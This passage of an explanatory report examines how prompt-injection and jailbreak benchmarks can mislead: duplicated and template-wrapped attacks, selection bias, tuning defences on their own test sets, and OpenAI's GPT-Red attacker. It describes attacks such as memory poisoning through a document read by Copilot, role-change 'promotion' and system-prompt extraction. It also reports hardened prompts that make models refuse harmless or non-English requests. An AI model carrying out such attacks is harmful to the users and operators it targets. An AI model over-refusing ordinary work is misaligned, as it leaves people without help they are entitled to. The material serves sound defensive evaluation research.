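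Builders also remove duplicates, which would otherwise let one attack count many times in the score. Toyer and colleagues found 294,680 distinct texts among the 563,349 attacks in Tensor Trust, so nearly half the records were repeats. Chen and colleagues, who also ignored differences in capitals and spacing, counted 271,378. PICorpus contains 444,498 attack instructions after the removal of exact duplicates, but many of these differ by only a few words. The collection also includes competition entries that failed, so a test that used all of it would consist largely of attacks that had never worked.

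### How a filter can create a difference

Suppose a builder tries 1,000 candidate attacks on two models, A and B. Each model falls to 100 of them, and 40 of the attacks break both. On the full set both models have an ASR of 10%, so they are equally breakable. What happens next depends on which attacks the builder keeps:

| Attacks kept | Number | ASR of A | ASR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
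| Those that broke A | 100 | 100% | 40% |
| Those that broke B | 100 | 40% | 100% |
| Those that broke either | 160 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

If the builder keeps only the attacks that broke model A, model B appears much safer, and keeping only those that broke B reverses the ranking. This is selection bias, because the difference comes from how the attacks were chosen and not from the models. Keeping every attack that broke either model makes their rates equal again, but raises both to more than six times their value on the full set. The comparison is also still biased for a third model that played no part in the selection. If that model is just as breakable but its weaknesses are unrelated to those of A and B, its ASR on the 160 attacks will be about 10%, and it will wrongly appear much safer than either.

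The same thing can happen to a developer who is hardening a system prompt. Suppose the developer collects the 100 attacks that broke the original prompt and reruns them on a reworded version, using the same model. The ASR drops from 100% to 40%. But 60 attacks that the original resisted now succeed, so the total number of successful attacks hasn't changed. The developer misses this because the test doesn't include those 60 attacks. Any change that only affects which attacks succeed, and not how many, will look like an improvement on this test.

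Chance adds to the effect because a model's answers vary from run to run. Some attacks get into the corpus because they happened to work the one time the builder tried them, and some of these will fail when the developer reruns them, even against the original prompt. Running the attacks against both the original and new prompts on the same day removes this part of the error. The developer can remove the rest only by including attacks that the original prompt resisted.

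The size of the bias depends on how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. If 90 of the 100 attacks on A also broke B, B's ASR on A's corpus would be 90% and the false difference would be small. The Decoder reported on an earlier competition in which attacks that worked on one model usually worked on others. One attack succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. But all three are Google models, and related models may well share more weaknesses than models from different companies. If so, attacks chosen for breaking one company's model will succeed more often on that company's other models than on its competitors' models. Scale AI avoids this problem by not letting anyone who chooses the prompts see a model's responses.

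### What large corpora leave out

A corpus can be free of copies and of selection bias and still lack whole kinds of attack. To check for this, researchers need a list of the kinds. Damianakis and Psounis made one, PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how the attacker constructed the text. Its six classes cover attacks that manipulate the instruction itself, fake its source, disguise the text, offer a reason to comply, invent a situation in which complying makes sense, or dictate the form of the answer. The classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and one attack may combine several.

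They then used a model to label 8,663 attack templates, 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 sampled at random from LLMail-Inject. The model's labels agreed closely with the first author's independent labels on 300 templates. Most attacks combined several techniques, but drew them from only a few of the six classes. Widely used agent benchmarks tested only part of the range, and the attackers in LLMail-Inject favoured classes that those benchmarks undersample. A defence could therefore do well on the usual benchmarks after little testing against the methods that people used against a live defence.

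LLMail-Inject may still not be the right model for other benchmarks. Its entrants attacked one kind of application and adapted to its defences, and they might have favoured different methods against a different filter. About 98% of distinct submissions failed, so the sample shows which methods entrants tried rather than which ones worked.

Chang and colleagues examine how an attack relates to the user's task and to the system around the model, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out. They describe indirect injections by nine properties with two values each. For example, the text may come from a trusted or an untrusted source, be visible or hidden, and act at once or wait for a condition. In one of their real cases, a document about Albert Einstein carried an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary had been helpful. When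 the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory that affected later conversations, so a test that stopped after the summary would have missed the attack.

Chang and colleagues applied the nine properties to nine benchmarks and found that most covered only a small part of the possible range. Even with all nine benchmarks combined, 13% of the possible pairs of values never occurred. They warn against mistaking size for coverage. The 208,095 attacks in LLMail-Inject, for example, amounted to four scenarios for their purposes. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a similar problem with automated attack tools, where finding more attacks produced more copies without more coverage. When Chang and colleagues altered 40 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office-type tasks, to give them missing properties,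 some of the new versions exposed successful attacks that the originals had not.

The 13% figure understates the gaps in coverage. Nine properties with two values each give 144 pairs of values, so roughly 19 pairs are missing. But the same properties give 512 full combinations, and six carefully chosen cases are enough to include every pair, a well-known result in software testing. A benchmark could therefore include every pair and still leave 506 combinations untried. The Copilot attack depended on several properties at once. It came from an untrusted document, waited for a condition, changed the assistant's memory and left the user's task intact.

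### Representative of which attackers?

A representative sample of attacks is hard to draw because attackers respond to what defenders test and fix. In Tensor Trust, victims who returned within a week of a breach changed their defence 78% of the time. Attacks from the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against those players, relative to other defenders. Anyone who wanted to keep stealing from them had to find another method, so a sample of one month's attacks would have been a poor guide to the next month's.

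There is also no natural population of attacks to sample from. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, nearly all of them useless to an attacker. In the probabilistic threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues, the tester specifies a distribution of attackers' goals. The tester can assume one, but data on past attacks cannot show that the assumption will hold once attackers have encountered the new defence.

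A benchmark can be representative in a more limited sense if its attacks are sampled from those that one deployment has received. A shop could randomly sample last month's attacks on its support bot and use them to estimate how often a new system prompt would stop similar attacks. The estimate may be useful for a while if most attackers copy whatever is circulating online, as many Tensor Trust players copied one another. It would be of very little use for predicting whether the prompt would withstand a competitor willing to spend a week extracting it.

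The alternative is to aim for coverage by including every known kind of attack and reporting the results for each kind separately. Suppose a defence stops every attack in five of the six PIAtlas classes and half of those in the sixth. If the sixth class makes up 2% of the corpus, the overall ASR is 1%. But an attacker who discovers the weakness can use only the sixth class and will succeed half the time. Whoever assembled the corpus chose the 2% share, which has no bearing on what that attacker does. Separate results for each class would show the developer where the defence is weak and needs work.

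Coverage does not measure the probability that a real-world attack will succeed, so a developer who needs to estimate losses must still make assumptions about who will attack and how. Coverage also depends on the list of attack kinds. Damianakis and Psounis checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, which is good evidence that PIAtlas covers the attacks people have already described. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of, and Damianakis and Psounis treat the six classes as an approximation that new attacks could overturn. Finally, the corpus may contain only a weak version of some kind of attack, such as a clumsy disguise, and its failure is little reason to expect a better version to fail.

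## How duplicates and templates distort a score

A large corpus can make a score look more precise than it is. If many of a tester's 5,000 attacks repeat one another, they may provide only as much information as a much smaller set. Some repeats are exact copies. Others are rewordings, which are harder to find because two texts can share few words and still try the same trick. A builder may also put one text into several fixed frames, such as a tool output and a system message, and count each version as a new attack. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that more than 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular dataset, are near-identical to another request in the set.

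Repeated attacks make a score look more precise than it is. They can also change the score if they are easier or harder to stop than the rest.

### How many attacks a corpus is worth

The effective sample size of a corpus is the number of independent attacks that would measure the ASR equally precisely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the standard approximation for n attacks that come in groups of m:

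effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0, attacks in the same group have results no more alike than attacks from different groups, and all n attacks count. If ρ is 1, every attack in a group has the same result, so the corpus gives only as much information as one attack per group. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 5,000 attacks give about as much information as 1,470 independent ones.

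Suppose a corpus has 100 attacks in ten families of ten. A system prompt stops every attack in eight families and none in the other two, so the ASR is 20%. A tester who treats the attacks as independent will calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28%. That interval is too narrow, because the tester has tried only ten different ideas, two of which worked.

One way to allow for this is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test's own results. The ordinary version draws 100 individual attacks at random, with repeats allowed. The grouped version draws ten whole families, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the ASR. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the ASRs runs from 0% to 50%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups. Even methods that allow for groups can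 be unreliable on small tests. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only one method, a Bayesian one that modelled the groups explicitly, gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without grouping for Anthropic models on ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so tripling it is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error grew by 10%.

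Repeated responses to the same attack also form a group. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged harmful. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but these 1,640 responses were not independent trials. One of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

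Which groups matter depends on what the tester wants to predict. Das and colleagues tested many system prompts, but they have a sample of only three attacks for predicting how a new attack would perform.

Successful attacks can also repeat one another, so ten of them may reveal ten weaknesses or only one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) therefore discounts successful jailbreaks according to how many techniques they share. Under its formula, ten equally reliable jailbreaks count as ten if they have no techniques in common, as 1.8 if every two of them overlap by half, and as one if they all use identical techniques.

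### A corpus built from five wrappers

The most detailed study of repetition in an attack corpus is *CASCADE*, in which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) built an input filter of the same name for applications that connect a model to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. They then audited their own results record by record.

The audit's latest version corrects two earlier ones. The first reported that the whole system flagged 61.05% of attacks, a measure called recall. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reran the code, they found that this was the recall of 93 text-matching rules running alone. The full pipeline, which also compares each text with a set of reference texts, had a recall of 94.77%. The second version attributed the higher recall to the comparison stage. The third withdraws that claim because the pipeline turned out to contain a different set of rules from the one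 they had tested alone.

CASCADE is a filter rather than a system prompt, but its miss rate corresponds to a prompt's ASR, and both are averages over a corpus of attacks. If a benchmark builder multiplies attacks by putting them in template frames, and a hardened prompt happens to make the model refuse those frames, the prompt's security score will rise for the same reason CASCADE's recall did.

The corpus contains 5,000 records, of which 3,479 are attacks and 1,521 are harmless. In total, 3,281 records (65.6% of the corpus) wrap a text in one of five fixed templates that imitate messages between a model and its tools. The script that made these records was gone, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recovered their origins by removing the wrapper and searching the rest of the corpus for the text inside, which they found in 3,240 cases. They then grouped each text with its copies and wrapped versions.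 This gave 1,286 groups, so the corpus has at most that many independent units.

For the 93 rules, the 95% interval for recall is 59.4% to 62.7% when treating the records as independent and 58.1% to 64.0% when resampling whole groups. The wider interval is about what 1,050 independent attacks would give, less than a third of the 3,479 in the corpus. For the pipeline, resampling groups widens the interval from 94.0% to 95.5% to 93.7% to 95.7%, about what 1,900 independent attacks would give. The effective sample size differs between the two systems because the correlation within groups depends on the system being tested.

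Even the wider intervals are too narrow for predicting results on new wrappers. The corpus has 2,534 wrapped attacks but only four attack wrappers, and resampling the texts doesn't add any more wrappers. The 93 rules flagged 54% of the attacks in each of two wrappers, 93% in another and all 77 in the last, which is too much variation to predict how they would do on a fifth.

The wrappers also reveal which texts are attacks, because four of them contain only attacks and the fifth contains only harmless texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested a rule that checks only for the four attack wrappers. It found 72.84% of all attacks in the corpus with no false alarms, while the 93 rules found 61.05% with 92 false alarms.

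A filter can reasonably flag the attack wrappers themselves, since one of them, for instance, announces a hidden instruction. But then most of the test consists of checking 2,534 times whether the filter recognises four passages. A wrapper-only rule is a useful baseline for any corpus built from templates because it measures how well a defence could score without reading the attacks. The equivalent test for a system prompt would put harmless requests into the attack wrappers. If the model refuses those as often as it refuses the attacks, the score is little evidence of how the prompt handles the requests inside the wrappers.

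### The same text with and without its wrapper

Wrapped attacks might be easier to detect simply because the builder happened to wrap the more obvious ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ruled this out by comparing the pipeline's decision on each wrapped text with its decision on the same text alone:

| | Flagged alone | Flagged in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks (2,493 pairs) | 86.00% | 97.99% |
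| Harmless texts (747 pairs) | 21.15% | 3.21% |

The text is the same in each pair, so the difference comes from the wrapper, which made the pipeline more accurate on both attacks and harmless texts. Many pairs share a source text, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also counted each source once. Wrapping raised the detection rate for 87 of the 616 attack texts and lowered it for 18. It lowered the false alarm rate for 102 of the 549 harmless texts and raised it for 4.

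The wrapper's effect on harmless texts is partly due to its length. One component of the pipeline searches the first 100 characters of the input for words such as "password". The harmless wrapper is 96 characters long, so it pushes nearly all of the actual text out of range. This explains 22 of the 139 pairs in which the pipeline flagged a harmless text only when it appeared without the wrapper.

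The pipeline's overall figures depend on how many wrapped records the corpus contains. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, recall (the share of attacks detected) falls from 94.77% to 85.84%, and the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged) rises from 11.70% to 21.13%. If the corpus had contained twice as many wrapped attacks and the pipeline had detected them at the same rate, overall recall would have been 96.1% with no change to the filter.

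Exact copies distorted these figures much less. Removing the 1,351 surplus copies, 27% of all records in the corpus, changed each figure by less than one percentage point. The copies were spread across easy and hard texts, so they mostly affected precision.

### An advantage that the average hid

The pipeline's reference set has 561 distinct texts, 412 of which also appear word for word in the test corpus. The filter may therefore have recognised some test texts without being able to detect similar ones. A system prompt that quotes example attacks would have the same advantage if the test included those examples.

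When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed the 609 overlapping records and recalculated, the pipeline's results improved slightly. Recall rose from 94.77% to 94.94% and the false positive rate fell from 11.70% to 9.94%. The overlap didn't seem to have helped the filter.

But about nine in ten of the overlapping records were texts without wrappers, which the pipeline misses most often. Removing them raised the wrapped share of the attacks from 73% to almost 80%, which increased recall. Comparing only unwrapped attacks avoids this problem. The pipeline flagged 92.41% of the 303 unwrapped attacks in its reference set and 83.18% of the 642 outside it.

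Some of that difference may arise because whoever chose the reference texts picked especially typical attacks. The overlap also didn't help with harmless texts, where the false positive rate was 21.77% on texts in the reference set and 19.01% on the rest. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a check that removes overlapping records and measures only the overall score. Removing those records also changes the mix of easy and hard attacks, which can cancel out the effect of removing the overlap.

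### Blocked, or referred to a person

CASCADE can allow a text, deny it or refer it to a person for review. Recall and the false positive rate allow for only two outcomes, so someone has to decide whether a referral counts as a block. The table gives the results under both conventions, for the pipeline alone and with an added Llama 3 model that reviews some of the referrals:

| | Referral counts as a block | Only denial counts |
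|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Pipeline: false positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| With review model: recall | 94.77% | 42.28% |
| With review model: false positive rate | 11.70% | 4.73% |

A vendor could truthfully report that the pipeline wrongly denied only 1.51% of harmless texts, but it also denied only 28 of the 3,479 attacks. Combining the 1.51% with the recall of 94.77% would be misleading, because no filter achieved both.

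The first convention also hides changes in outcome and the work left to reviewers. Adding the review model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, 30% of the corpus, yet the figures in the first column stayed the same. The pipeline alone referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş think would rule it out for most deployments. That percentage is high partly because 70% of the corpus consists of attacks, whereas most real traffic is legitimate. The pipeline referred about 10% of harmless texts, and roughly 17% of those without wrappers, which would still be a heavy burden for an application with many users.

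All 23 harmless texts that the pipeline denied had set off the component that searches for words such as "password", and one was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. Of the 28 attacks it denied, 24 were among the first 48 records of the run, because the pipeline used different thresholds while it was warming up. The duplicates allowed a direct test of whether the order of the records mattered. Twelve of those 24 attacks had an identical copy later in the corpus, and the pipeline referred the copy instead of denying it.

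Testers of system prompts face the same scoring choice. An assistant that receives an injected order to send an email may refuse, comply or ask the user to confirm. Counting a request for confirmation as a successful defence lowers the ASR, but that defence depends on how carefully users read such requests.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited only their own system, and no other detector has been through the same audit. Their role as its builders is less worrying than usual, because most of the findings are unfavorable to the system and they published the individual records for others to check. A bigger problem is that they developed the filter on the same 5,000 records, so its recall on new attacks is probably below even the reported 85.84%. Some labels are also wrong. One of the eight false positives they read was an explicit request for software to take over a vehicle's controls, which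 the filter had been right to flag. The wrappers in this corpus were also unusually revealing, and putting attacks and harmless texts into the same neutral wrappers would probably distort the score much less.

### Checking for overlap before the test

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the overlap after they had published results, while Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, looked for it before testing. ESLD detects prompt injections from the internal activity of a safety model, and Narendra wanted to test it on attacks from sources that were not in its training data. This test is valid only if the sources differ, and public datasets often include examples taken from one another.

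Narendra compared each source with all the others of its class, attack or harmless, and measured two rates. The first was the share of prompts that had a run of 13 words in common with another source. The second was the share that had a close paraphrase in another source, defined as a semantic (cosine) similarity of at least 0.85. A source had to stay at or below 5% on both. AdvBench shared few long runs of words with other sources but had a paraphrase rate of about 15%, so a check for copied wording alone would not have excluded it. HarmBench, another well-known set of harmful requests, failed with about 10%. In each of the fourteen sources that Narendra used, at most 0.07% of prompts had copied wording and at most 0.87% had paraphrases.

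Setting a ceiling in advance makes it harder for testers to drop a source because of disappointing results, but it leaves them some discretion. Narendra also excluded the WildJailbreak dataset for a paraphrase rate of about 3.5%, which is below the ceiling. Harmless prompts need the same check as attacks, since repeats among them distort the false refusal rate. An audit in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

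Narendra's checks compare sources with each other, so a source containing only a thousand rewordings of one attack could easily pass. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also looks for repeats within a set by comparing the short runs of characters that two questions share. It found 38 redundant questions among 200, all from the same source. It therefore counts the set as 162 questions, which makes the proper confidence interval 1.11 times as wide as it would be for 200.

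Neither method would reliably have found the groups in the CASCADE corpus. Two records with different texts share most of their characters if they use the same long wrapper, while two records with the same short text may share few if their wrappers differ. A similarity check could therefore group the records by wrapper and miss the repeated attacks inside, so a tester has to remove the wrappers first.

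## When a defence is tuned on the attacks that certify it

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş scored their filter on the same 5,000 records they had used to develop it. Developers can easily do the same with a system prompt, because hardening usually works as a loop. The developer runs a set of attacks, reads the ones that succeeded, rewrites the prompt to stop them and runs the attacks again, until the score reaches a target. If the final run uses the attacks that guided the rewriting, a score of 99% means that the developer has fixed nearly all the failures already found. It is much weaker evidence that the prompt will stop held-out attacks, which played no part in writing, tuning or choosing the defence. When a gain on a benchmark's attacks does not carry over to other attacks, researchers call it test-set overfitting.

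### How toolmakers describe the loop

Several companies sell tools that automate this work. SplxAI's *System Prompt Hardening* (2024) describes one in which the user picks the risks to test for, sees the share of attacks that succeeded under each, and pastes in the current prompt. The tool then writes a new prompt and highlights the changes. SplxAI advises running the attacks first so that the tool can add instructions aimed at the weaknesses they expose, since without those results it can only tidy the prompt.

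SplxAI tried the tool on two mock assistants for a travel company. The ASR fell from 67% to 22% on the first and from 67% to 15% on the second. The number of attacks also changed between runs, from 1,987 to 1,610 for the first and from 1,734 to 1,889 for the second, so the later runs were not exact repeats. SplxAI does not say whether the later attacks were new, or whether they used techniques absent from the first run. The new prompts probably helped, but these figures can't establish how much of the improvement would remain on held-out attacks.

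A new prompt can also have problems that a falling ASR doesn't reveal. SplxAI's second prompt tells the assistant to turn away any message that isn't in English, which would block many translation attacks but also customers who write in Spanish. Both hardened prompts still contain the secret key from the originals, so anyone who extracts the text also gets the key. SplxAI did check that the assistants still answered permitted questions, and reported no loss of function.

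Mend.io's *Introducing System Prompt Hardening* describes a similar product, which rewrites prompts automatically, gives a risk score from 1 to 100, keeps testing after deployment and logs the results for auditors. The product page, *System prompt hardening*, adds that automated red teaming checks whether attacks can still manipulate the application. In its announcement, Mend.io does not say whether the attacks in the later tests differ from those that guided the rewriting, so customers should ask before using the score as evidence.

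Fakier, in *Harder, Better, Prompter, Stronger*, works through the loop by hand using promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. The first prompt says only that the model is an assistant at a fictional company, and every model complies to some degree when an attacker "promotes" it to a new job. Fakier adds rules against changes of identity, which work on some of the models, and later bans medical advice after an attack asks for it. The last prompt repeats its rules in several layers and stops the promotion attack on all the models, but the attack text is the same one that defeated the first prompt. The piece is a tutorial, with no security score and no mention of held-out attacks.

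MEGA Security's *How well do today's frontier and small LLMs defend their system prompts* has the most detailed before-and-after scores. The project hardened three system prompts on each of eight models by having a Claude model rewrite each prompt for up to five rounds. The goal was to block 95% of jailbreaks and injections and every attempt to extract the prompt or personal data. The average share of attacks blocked rose from 50% to 100% for the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 91% to 100% for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7.

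MEGA Security tried to avoid overfitting by dividing its attacks into a tuning part and a scoring part, and keeping a new prompt only if it passed a check on each. On the scoring part, the share of attacks blocked could not fall more than six percentage points below the original prompt's, and refusals of legitimate requests had to stay under a limit. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 as a job-search assistant, no rewrite passed the other checks without exceeding the refusal limit, so MEGA Security kept the original prompt.

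Attacks that help decide which prompt to keep are no longer held out, although MEGA Security describes its check on the scoring part as a guard on held-out generalisation. The effect is probably small, because there were at most five rounds and the check rejected only prompts that did clearly worse. A bigger concern is that the tuning and scoring parts come from one pool of 400 attacks, some of which the project generated from lists of techniques, such as asking for the prompt as a summary or as code. MEGA Security does not say whether each technique appears in only one part. If techniques appear in both, a rewrite that stops one in the tuning part will probably stop it in the scoring part too.

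### The loop as a search problem

Jawad and Brunel turn the loop into a search. They add a passage called a shield to the end of a system prompt, and look for the shield that leaks least. The shield must keep answers to ordinary questions at least 90% as close to a set of reference answers as they were without it. GPT-4o mini generates five shields, and the researchers test each one against 50 extraction attacks. They then give the model the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and it generates five more, for up to ten rounds. The search ends early if a shield meets the 90% requirement and has a leakage score below 0.65.

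The leakage score combines the results of the 50 attacks:

leakage = (1/10) × ln(sum of e^(10 × r) over the attacks)

Here r is the share of the prompt's words that an answer reproduces in order. The formula is a smooth version of the maximum, so one very successful attack raises the score more than many weak ones. This suits a secret, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. But the target is hard to interpret. If none of the 50 attacks recovers any words, the score is still ln(50)/10, or 0.39. A score of 0.65 could mean that every attack recovered 26% of the prompt, or that 49 recovered nothing and one recovered 64%. If a developer reports only that the loop "reached its target", readers can't tell these cases apart.

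For their final result, Jawad and Brunel tested the finished shields on four sets of attacks that had played no part in the search. By the model judge's count, the polite requests made GPT-5 mini leak its prompt 54% of the time with no defence, 40% with a plain order not to reveal the prompt, and 13% with the shield. Across all the models, prompts and attack sets, leak rates with the shield were between 0% and 13%.

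These results are good evidence that tuning can improve resistance to attacks outside the tuning set, but weaker evidence that it does so for unfamiliar techniques. The 50 tuning attacks distract the model and then ask it to repeat or reformat its prompt, and two of the four test sets also contain formatting requests. Jawad and Brunel warn that the benefit may not transfer to attack families that the search did not include.

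### How close the defence came to the test

"Held out" can mean anything from a few reworded attacks to a test by outsiders. The table ranks the ways a defence can be exposed to its test, from most exposure to least.

| What the defence and the test share | What a good score leaves untested |
|---|---|
| The same attacks | Every other attack, even a rewording |
| The same attack families | Other techniques |
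| The same dataset, with different families | Attacks from people with other aims or targets |
| The same attack generator | Attacks that this generator would not find |
| Only public knowledge of the benchmark | Attacks unlike the published ones |
| Nothing | Attacks that someone revises in response to the defence |

The ranking is rough. If a dataset contains many near-copies, a random split may put almost the same attacks in both halves. A generator that keeps finding new techniques could also be a harder test than an unrelated collection of old templates.

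In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) used the same attacks for tuning and testing in one experiment. They gave a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts, and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80% across them. Their defence was to place an example of an attack and a refusal before the user's message. For each of 21 system prompts, they tried 100 such examples against 99 attacks and chose the one with the lowest ASR. They then tested the chosen examples on 55 other system prompts against the same 99 attacks. The chosen examples did better than random ones on 91% of those prompts.

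Some of that advantage may come from how well the examples suited those 99 attacks. In a larger experiment on 82 models, Helm and colleagues chose examples using 99 attacks and tested them on 550. Only 30 attacks were in both sets, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. An example tuned on a randomly chosen model did no better than a random example according to the main judge, but slightly better according to a second. This is consistent with reused attacks having inflated the first result, but the two experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't establish that reuse was the cause.

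Helm and colleagues also found that when they gave models their own best examples, the share of harmless requests that the models answered fell from 73% to 41%. A tuning loop that measured only attacks would miss this drop. On held-out attacks, ASR fell by about as much as refusals of harmless requests rose, so the tuning had mostly found examples that made models refuse more requests of every kind.

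OpenAI disclosed that two of its injection tests for GPT-5.2 were splits of the training data and therefore did not measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, left whole attack methods out of training instead. Their defence is a small model that rewrites the user's message before the main model reads it. They tested it on five methods that revise a jailbreak after each refusal, each time training it only on attacks from the other methods. This is a much better test of new techniques than a random split. But two of the methods, PAIR and TAP, are closely related, because TAP adds a branching search to PAIR's approach, so the defence tested on one could still train on the other. The harmful requests in training and testing also came from the same dataset, though from different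 parts of it.

The defence of Kaneko and colleagues also keeps learning during the test, updating after every five inputs. According to one judge, attacks generated by the AutoDAN method succeeded against one model 67% of the time with no defence, 40% with the defence but no updates, and 23% with updates. The 40% is the better estimate for an attack method new to the defence. The 23% may be fair for a deployed system that keeps learning, but only if the system has already received attacks of that kind.

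Robust prompt optimization (RPO), a defence from 2024, generates its own training attacks. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* that RPO alternates between improving an attack against the current defence and improving the defence against that attack. The defence is a string of text that RPO adds to the user's input, and it stays the same after training. Testing RPO on attacks from the same optimiser would therefore use the same generator for training and testing. Hand-written jailbreaks from elsewhere would have less in common with its training attacks. Nasr and colleagues later ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences, including RPO, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

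### The luckiest of twenty prompts

A developer can inflate a score without reading the attacks, by testing many versions of a system prompt and reporting the best result. Suppose twenty versions all have a true ASR of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 independent attacks. The number of successful attacks will vary around 10 by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. On average, the lowest of the twenty results will be about 5. The developer picks the version with that result and reports a security score of 95%, although that version is no better than the others. On 100 new attacks, its expected ASR is 10%.

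With 200 versions, the best would show an ASR of about 3%. A larger corpus reduces the error, so with twenty versions and 1,000 attacks the best would show about 8%. Duplicates increase the error. If the 100 attacks are 25 attacks in four copies each, and copies always give the same result, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the twenty versions will block every attack, compared with about one in 2,000 for 100 independent attacks.

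In practice the effect is usually smaller, because developers tend to run every version on the same attacks. If a few strong attacks beat nearly every version, the versions' scores will differ less by chance. Some versions may also be truly better than others, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. Its score will still be too favourable on average, but the developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of attacks and reporting its score on another. Jawad and Brunel tried up to 50 shields on the same 50 attacks, so the winning leakage scores contain some luck. Their published leak rates do not have this bias, because they come from other attacks.

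### Letting each score guide the next version

In the example above, the developer wrote all twenty versions before testing any of them. In a hardening loop, each version depends on the results of earlier ones, which can make the error much larger. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies it in the leaderboards of machine learning competitions.

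Suppose a developer tests k versions of a defence on n attacks. If the developer fixes the versions in advance, the largest gap between a measured ASR and the true one grows roughly like √(log k / n). If the developer can choose each version in response to earlier scores, the gap can grow like √(k / n). Going from 20 versions to 2,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.6 and the second by 10. In the second case, the developer would need a hundred times as many attacks to keep the error from growing.

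The difference arises because small gains from luck can accumulate. Blum and Hardt imagine a contestant who submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that happen to score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Their small advantages add up, so the combination scores far above 50% on those questions, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. A developer could do something similar by testing optional sentences one at a time and combining all those that seemed to lower the ASR. If each sentence merely changes which attacks succeed, the combined prompt may do well on the corpus but no better than the original on other attacks.

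These expressions describe how errors grow, so they can't be used to correct a particular score. The √(k / n) rate is also a worst case, which a contestant can reach by deliberately exploiting the scores. A developer who tries five sensible rewrites is unlikely to come close to it.

In another way, though, the theory understates how much the hardening loop can inflate scores, because it assumes that the developer sees only scores. In the loop, the developer or the rewriting model usually reads the successful attacks too. One rewrite may then be enough for a perfect score on fifty attacks, since the new prompt can describe all fifty and tell the model to refuse them. A vendor that discloses how many versions it tried should therefore also disclose which people or models read the attacks.

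### GPT-Red, an attacker that trains its own targets

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version of this loop. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It is given a goal, such as making an agent send private data to an outside server, and controls one thing the agent will read, such as a search result. It tries attacks on a defending model, studies the responses and submits its best attempt. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the defending models when they resisted and finished the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

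OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a security score of 99.95% against the same attacker that helped train the model. Whether the result carries over to other attacks depends on what OpenAI held out of training.

For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every task in which an agent writes software. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. They note that mistakes in the labels and scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so not all the failures are real.

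They then let GPT-Red make new attacks on GPT-5.6, in scenarios from a public competition in late 2025 that were not part of its training. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, even though it could revise its attacks against the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition. The judge had recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a mistake.

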